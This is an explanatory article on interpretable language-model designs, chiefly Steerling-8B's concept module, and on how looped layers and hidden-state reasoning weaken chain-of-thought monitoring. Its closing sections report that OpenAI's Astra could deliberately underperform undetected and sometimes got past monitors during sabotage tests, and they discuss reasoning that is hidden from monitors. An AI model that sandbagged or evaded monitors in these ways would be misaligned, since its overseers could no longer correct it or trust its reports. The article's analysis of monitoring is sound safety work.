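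The main example from Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Designers had introduced these changes to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable. If the same holds for language models, some of the benefit of sparse training may be available without the extra computing. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

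Goodfire has also published evidence from a mixture-of-experts language model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of the model's neuron activations raised its loss by 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). This increase is small but not negligible. At a loss of 2 nats, it would be about 0.06 nats, close to the increase in GPT-2 small's loss when researchers removed its LayerNorm.

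These findings are consistent with the test of single weights, in which almost none of the weights in dense models had a reliable description. A neuron can respond to one recognizable thing even though it combines thousands of weights that mean little individually. An analyst could describe when the neuron is active but would still have to work out how those weights produce its response. In OpenAI's sparse model, the neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights to explain.

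## Steerling-8B: routing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) introduced a language model with about 8 billion parameters, trained to express its predictions in terms of about 33,000 concepts that the company chose in advance. These concepts have known meanings from the start, whereas an analyst who finds a small circuit in a weight-sparse model still has to work out what its neurons mean. Each of Steerling-8B's output scores is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, from concepts discovered during training, and from a remainder. This makes the last step of the computation readable, but it doesn't explain how the preceding 32 transformer layers compute those concepts. Nearly all the figures on the model's performance and interpretability come from Guide Labs.

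### Concept bottlenecks and four other approaches

Steerling-8B builds on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The model first predicts a set of concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, it might first predict the wing colour and the shape of the beak. Accuracy drops if the list of concepts leaves out something useful, so later hybrid versions add a side channel that carries other information.

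*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at the ACL conference, sorts designs of this general kind into five approaches. Functional transparency builds a network from operations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as a sum of separate curves, one for each input. Concept alignment ties internal variables to concepts people recognize, and concept bottlenecks are its main example. Representational decomposability splits the internal representation into independent parts, as in Backpack models, which give each word several fixed sense vectors and add them up. Explicit modularization divides the network into modules and uses a router to choose which ones process an input. Latent sparsity induction encourages a standard network to use few connections or active units, as weight-sparse training does.

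Steerling-8B is an example of concept alignment, but it also uses an idea from representational decomposability, since its named and discovered concepts are trained to be independent. It also has a side channel, which makes it a hybrid bottleneck. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe hybrids as gaining capability, but with explanations that match the computation less closely.

### A prediction as a sum of concepts

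Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can fill in several at once. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes its concept module, which sits between the last transformer layer and the output matrix.

Let h be the vector that the last layer produces for a token. One small network uses h to compute an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 named concepts. Another computes an activation uⱼ for each of 101,196 discovered ones. Every concept also has a learned embedding, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, of the same length as h. The module then forms

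h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

The remainder, ε, is called the residual and is unrelated to the residual stream. The score of an output token y is the dot product of h̄ with that token's output vector W_y, so concept i contributes exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y).

Suppose a text begins "The patient was given a" and only two continuations are possible. With made-up numbers, the sum could look like this:

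| Part | Activation | Contribution to "drug" | Contribution to "gift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (named) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Celebrations (named) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The softmax gives "drug" a probability of 88%. If we set the activation of "medicine" to zero, the score of "drug" falls by exactly 2.7, to 0.8, and its probability falls to 33%. We can calculate this effect without running the network again.

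The edit has to leave ε at its old value. If the module recalculated ε afterwards, ε would absorb the whole change and the output would stay the same, because the three parts always add up to h. For the same reason, one could split any transformer's output this way, even with meaningless concepts. The sum is informative only if training makes the concepts match their names and keeps the residual small.

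### Training losses that fill the concept module

Guide Labs combines four losses. The first is the ordinary prediction loss, applied to h̄. The second, the concept loss, compares the activations with labels on the training text. A label covers a whole chunk, usually of about 150 tokens on web pages, and doesn't specify which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the chunk:

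1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where each k is now the concept's activation at one token. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 0.64.

The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct whatever the labelled concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the residual. The fourth penalizes correlation between k̂ and û. Without this penalty, a discovered concept could duplicate the labelled concept "medicine", and turning off the labelled concept would leave medical content in place.

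Training also removes the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the network relies on it less. Early in training, the module uses the correct labels in place of its own predicted concepts. This limits leakage, in which the prediction loss pushes a concept's activation to carry information beyond what its name describes. The share of substitutions falls to half during the main training run, and to zero in a shorter second stage called mid-training.

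Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the unlabelled part learned concepts such as British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters and the word "you" in six languages.

### The scaling study and the "fixed tax"

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described interpretability as a fixed tax, a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model. They trained models of three sizes with and without a concept module, and the two versions had nearly the same average scores on five benchmarks.

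The larger study in 2026 compared standard next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Guide Labs trained every design at four levels of compute, with four to six model sizes at each level. Each model with the module used the same data and transformer as its counterpart without it.

With ten times as much compute, the loss of the best next-token model fell by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The gap therefore narrowed over the range tested, which is evidence against the module's overhead growing with scale. Guide Labs explains that the list of concepts has the same length in every model, so it adds proportionally more overhead to small ones. The module accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B.

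The claim that this holds across three orders of magnitude of compute depends on including Steerling-8B. The smaller runs span a factor of about 50 in compute, and models with and without the module can be compared directly over a factor of only about ten. Steerling-8B used roughly 700 times as much compute as the top of that narrower range, and it has no counterpart without the module. Its loss was 2.72 nats, while the curve fitted to the smaller concept models predicted 2.61. That is a fairly good prediction over such a distance, but it doesn't show what loss an ordinary model with the same training would have reached.

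### Do capability and interpretability improve together?

Guide Labs measured interpretability with four metrics and fitted a curve to each on the smaller diffusion models. The table compares the curves' predictions with the results for Steerling-8B.

| Metric | What it measures | Better | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
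| Independence loss | Correlation between named and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the score that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in the smaller models, but the first two are also training losses, so some improvement is unsurprising. All four describe the module and can't be applied to an ordinary transformer, so they don't show that larger models become easier to understand in general.

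Progress within a single run was also less smooth than the overall trend suggests. Concept alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's main run and then fell. In the last third, the named and discovered concepts became more entangled, and the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. Guide Labs blames a schedule that eventually masked about 80% of the tokens. Mid-training with a more even schedule and other changes repaired much of the damage, raising MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and lowering the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55.

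Concept alignment may also level off early. In a side experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 3.7 after 30 billion tokens, almost the final score of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that total compute is too coarse a measure, because larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups apart, while more data mainly helped the concepts match their names.

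### Benchmark scores against similar models

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares it with other base models of similar size, using scores that Guide Labs compiled. The general average covers HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense, knowledge and science. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the overall average also includes a harder mathematics test.

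| Model | Overall average | General average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Guide Labs estimates that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and says that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of their average. The 10% figure is roughly right, but OLMo 2, the best of the other models, scores almost 16 points higher than Steerling-8B.

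Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the two models closest to it in compute, only because of its mathematics scores. On the general tests it is more than two points behind both. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before mid-training, which added a large amount of mathematical text, so the lead probably reflects the data more than the architecture. Most of the other models' scores also come from their own developers, who may have used different test procedures. These results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but the controlled runs are better evidence of how much the module hurts performance.

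### How much goes through the residual

Guide Labs attributes 87.6% of Steerling-8B's output scores to concepts and 12.4% to the residual. Its measure adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the named concepts contributed 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones −5 and the residual 1, the measure would attribute 91% of the score to concepts, even though their contributions cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual. The measure also counts named and discovered concepts together, so a high value doesn't show that the named ones account for most of the output scores.

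Guide Labs ran two further experiments to test how much the residual matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without one levelled off at about 31% accuracy on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Yet removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This could be because the residual mainly helps a network learn, as RoPE seemed to in the models that later worked without it. The two models also differ greatly in size and training.

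The residual may have a large effect on particular tokens even if its effect on average benchmark scores is small. When the top two candidate tokens are nearly tied, even a small residual can determine which one ranks first. Someone monitoring the model for a rare behaviour would therefore need to check the residual on the relevant outputs.

### Who labelled the concepts

Other language models did most of the labelling. Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, wrote short descriptive tags for 44 million chunks of text, producing about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts that describe content, and Guide Labs added roughly 130 more for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment. A smaller model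 then learned to assign the concepts and labelled the entire training corpus.

Mistral also rated the concepts that the smaller model assigned to text outside its training data. Their average relevance was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present. Mistral's ratings may be slightly low, since human raters scored samples from the earlier stages about 0.4 points higher. Even so, many of the labels that Steerling-8B learned from describe the text only loosely.

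Guide Labs also showed nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in text about a concept, covering 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test with 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the lists, without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. This suggests that Mistral's names are at least as good as what people would write from the same evidence.

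### Does a concept mean what its name says?

A name that fits a group of texts may not describe what the model learned from them. The alignment metric tests this more directly by looking at the words that each concept's embedding promotes. Mistral, again the judge, gave an average score of 3.77, where 4 means that the words mostly represent the concept, with some noise, and 3 means that many of them are off topic.

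None of the four metrics would reliably detect leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept could detect sports correctly and promote sporting words, and its numerical contribution to each score would still be exact, but an analyst who relied on its name would miss part of what it does. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats leakage and inaccurate concept scores as separate failures because either can occur without the other, so showing that a model detects its concepts correctly does not rule out leakage.

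Mid-training stops replacing predicted concepts with labels, which makes this question more important. From then on, the prediction loss can shape every activation the module uses. Average alignment rose slightly during this stage, so the concepts still promoted suitable words, but they could also have acquired hidden information.

### A readable last stage after 32 unreadable layers

In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversification. The concepts that contribute most to one part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", followed by "Retail Speculative Trading". These describe the topic well, but the same concepts could support the opposite advice. The list doesn't explain why the model recommended diversification, because the layers before the module had already computed that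 recommendation.

Guide Labs says explicitly that it promises answers to specific questions about an output, not an account of every neuron and attention head. To learn how the model activated the "Risk and Danger" concept, an analyst would have to study the transformer with the usual methods, such as circuit tracing.

The other two kinds of explanation that Steerling-8B offers don't fill this gap. One estimates which prompt tokens influenced the output by comparing each token with a mask, which the model learned in training to treat as missing information. The other retrieves similar passages from the training data. The February announcement describes this as tracing an output to its training data, but according to the technical report, it measures similarity, not whether a passage caused the output.

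### Steering and outside tests

If the model's predictions depend on the concepts, changing the concepts should change its text in the expected way. In its steering tests, Guide Labs added a concept's embedding to the hidden state in several earlier layers, rather than editing activations in the final sum as in the toy example. The effect then passed through the rest of the network, so it was no longer exactly predictable.

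Mistral rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

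Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them. Giving each concept a named place in the architecture was therefore not enough to make the model controllable. Guide Labs also had to train the model to respond to steering, and even then its combined score only matched that of prompting the earlier version.

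Guide Labs also had to correct how it suppresses concepts. Subtracting the concept for publishing lowered the scores of words such as "Penguin" but raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose output vectors point the other way. Guide Labs now subtracts only a concept's positive contributions to word scores.

Outside scrutiny has been limited. A commenter in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objects that a model trained to match concept labels could look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Because of the exact sum, changing a concept's activation does change the scores, which addresses part of the objection. But the important decisions could still happen earlier, with the concepts merely describing them.

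Outside researchers ran a more direct test in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), replacing Steerling-8B's predicted concept activations with chosen values to see whether this would correct its errors. They also studied an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They concluded overall that mechanistic methods can't correct language models' errors, even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. They described all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of Guide Labs' library is about medicine, so the study may not be a fair test of what the full library can do. They also edited the final activations rather than the earlier layers, where Guide Labs had trained the model to respond.

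## Depth, recurrence and whether long reasoning appears as text

Steerling-8B needs a special module to make the last step of its computation readable, but an ordinary transformer can write intermediate results as text without one. A transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token, so it has to write down these results when a problem takes more steps than that. Developers monitor this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. The architecture sets the limit, and other designs can raise it. Looping the layers multiplies it by the number of loops, and passing hidden states from one token to the next can raise it a thousandfold.

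### Information returns to the first layer only as text

Suppose a transformer has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer. When a token attends to earlier tokens at layer 20, for example, it can use only what their residual streams contained when they entered layer 20. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can't move down. A path that starts in layer 1 passes through at most 60 layers, however many tokens it crosses.

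The computation can return to layer 1 only through the text. Layer 60 produces a token, which the network takes as new input. The complete response can contain a chain of about 60,000 layers, but the chain has to pass through a written token at least once every 60 layers.

| Design | Longest path that avoids generated text, in layers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 60 |
| All layers looped three times | 180 |
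| Hidden state fed back at each of 1,000 steps | 60,000 |

A token can also carry far less information than a hidden state. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token conveys at most 18 bits. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 131,072 bits.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a case for monitoring on this limit. They argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, and that people can normally understand what it writes. The architecture supports only the first claim. The second depends on training, because a model trained to predict human writing tends to use words as people do. In principle, a model could use words with private meanings and still be subject to the depth limit.

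Korbak and colleagues list new architectures among the developments that could end this kind of monitoring, because a model that reasons in hidden states might not need to write down any of its thoughts. They recommend that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design and, if they deploy it, explain the decision in the model's system card (its published safety report). They also suggest studying hybrids that keep part of the reasoning visible.

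Some tasks seem to need many steps in a row. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, a standard 12-layer transformer scored near zero when it had to follow a chain of four links without writing out any intermediate steps. Theory also supports this. If widely believed but unproven conjectures hold, there are problems, including certain planning problems, that computers can solve efficiently but no shallow circuit of reasonable size can.

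### Measuring opaque serial depth

Layers are a crude unit of depth, because an attention layer performs more steps than a simple matrix multiplication and new designs may not have clear layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts basic operations instead. It treats the production of a whole response as one large circuit, in which each operation combines at most two numbers, and marks the points that people can read, such as the generated tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

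Operations that can run in parallel don't add depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. The limit on size rules out a table of every possible input and its answer, which would be shallow but far too large.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore calculate the depth of one circuit that works, which gives an upper bound. These are their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length:

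| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less, since doubling it adds only eight steps in the smallest model. The researchers also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds, though these are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. The bound was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixtures of experts are probably shallower, but they tested only one, a simple model with 28 layers.

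The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and developers have neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. A vocabulary of invented reasoning tokens and an average of several tokens' embeddings don't count. Ordinary text counts even if later training makes it garbled, so the measure shows how much reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as language, but not whether anyone can still read them.

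Sheffield and colleagues, whose paper comes from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also allow more powerful basic operations. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width, S the text length, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 86 steps and the total is 5,160. Feeding back hidden states 1,000 times would raise it to about 5.2 million. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model, so depths are comparable only if the same method produced them.

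By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would double every three to four years, whereas looping a whole network twice doubles it immediately.

The measure can also overstate how much a model can reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalization procedure that adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers, but each instance handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

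Not every running memory adds much depth. A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinearity at each token, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 sequential steps. Mamba's memory updates are linear, so a computer can combine two consecutive updates into one. By merging pairs in parallel, it can process 1,000 updates in about ten rounds.

### Looping the same layers

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. *LoopRPT* (2026) writes the process as

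h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ᵏ⁾, x), for k = 0, …, K − 1,

where x is the text so far, h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the hidden state after k loops and f is the same set of layers each time. The model predicts the next token from h⁽ᴷ⁾. Looping makes the computation deeper without adding weights to store, although every loop costs as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass through those layers.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, found that running their trained model with extra loops dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks. They trained only one such model at scale and call it a proof of concept. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the model has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and can run with 64.

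Later models have used fewer loops. The models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) use four, and Loopie, a 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, uses two. Loopie's developers say it overcomes a long-standing finding that, for the same compute, increasing the number of parameters works better than increasing the number of loops. These figures come from a survey that a language model compiled for the post's author, but they suggest that using a small number of loops is currently the most compute-efficient choice.

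Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary and are hard to check. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, cites unnamed studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic in a given pass, so any saving must come from reaching the same performance with a smaller or shorter computation.

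Limiting the loops per token doesn't always limit the depth of a whole response. Transformers store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version in which different loops share this store. The first loop at a new token could read what the last loop computed at the previous token, so information could return to an earlier stage without passing through text. If 60 layers are looped three times, each token could add up to 120 layers to the path, or about 120,000 over 1,000 tokens.

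Loops may also give monitors intermediate output to read. A model trained with varying numbers of loops can produce a token after any loop, so an analyst can see what it would have written if it had stopped earlier. A commenter on the forum post tried this with the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Zhu and colleagues' model and found that more than 95% of tokens were the same after every loop. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens that changed, but many of the changes only affected phrasing, and an analyst can't tell from a changed token why it changed.

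### Reasoning in hidden states

When a standard language model writes a token, it uses that token as its next input and discards most of what the last layer computed. Coconut, a method introduced by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, instead feeds the last hidden state back as the next input, without turning it into a token.

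This can help when a problem has several possible next steps. If a fact in a logic puzzle leads to three others, a model reasoning in text normally follows one of them and has to backtrack if it was wrong. A hidden state can represent all three at once, so the model can explore them together. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut outperformed written reasoning on some logic tasks that need a lot of search, and offered a better balance between accuracy and efficiency.

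Those results cover selected tasks, and most research on such models has been done at small scale. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and a related method, CODI, in models of up to about 4 billion parameters. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text, so that the model's hidden reasoning follows some of the same steps. There is not yet good evidence of how much a frontier developer would lose by keeping reasoning in text.

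A model can also write text and pass hidden states forward at the same time. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design with a continuous channel alongside its tokens. Users would still see a chain of thought, but long computations would no longer have to pass through it. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, which fills in text over several steps, also carries hidden states from step to step. Google researchers report that they can often work out what these states encode. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for interpreting hidden states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect them to become less effective as models grow.

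### OpenAI's Astra

The question became practical in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looped layers in its new frontier model, GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the response of Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's depth measure, that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

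Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper with Korbak, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that bound applies to a whole response, Astra is much closer to a standard transformer than to Coconut. But he didn't specify in the reply whether Astra's loops share stored keys and values, which could make depth grow with every token.

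A looped model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, so Kahn's description of the final answer as its only output in natural language is misleading. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation between tokens just as ordinary layers do. A model with more loops may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model.

Many critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. A developer who wants a deeper standard model has to train one, at greater expense, but may be able to train a looped model with few loops and increase the number later. Kahn also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

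### What a depth limit leaves unmonitored

A limit on depth ensures that a long computation leaves some trace in the text, but the trace may be incomplete or misleading. A large model does a great deal of computation in parallel on each pass, and only a little of it affects the next word. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

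Many harmful actions may also need few reasoning steps. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, which helps monitoring, but nothing in the architecture requires them to. OpenAI's tests of Astra are consistent with this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that require little reasoning.

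How much reasoning a model can do without writing it out also depends on how well it uses its layers. Canon layers add only a few steps to each layer, so a measure of depth would barely change, but they let Allen-Zhu's 12-layer model follow longer chains of links. This is another example of the difference between what an architecture can express and what a model learns in training.

Modest increases in depth may matter too. The post on Astra cites an estimate by Gould and colleagues that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate comes from comparing existing models that differ in more than depth. The post's author also expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

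It is unclear whether looping contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to models becoming more intelligent, not to changes in architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives several reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on monitoring the chain of thought: models now mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating that reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the cause unclear, but think greater depth could be a significant factor. To find out whether looping contributed, OpenAI would have to compare versions of Astra that differ only in looping.

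### What laboratories have promised

OpenAI's public commitments concern monitoring more than architecture. The company calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried not to train the chain of thought directly and will hold back further scaling "as needed". Gizmodo reports that Astra's system card also rules out further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", without defining it. A developer could meet such a vague commitment with almost any design.

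The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps monitors. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

Competition makes it harder for developers to voluntarily avoid hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning delivers the same performance for less money, a company that avoids it may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that neither used it. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* defines the "monitorability tax" as the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefits to society. An agreement to avoid hidden reasoning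 should be easier to maintain when this tax is smaller.

An agreement would also need a quantity companies are willing to disclose. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence of how their designs and training methods affect monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their architectures secret could report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both depths the same way.
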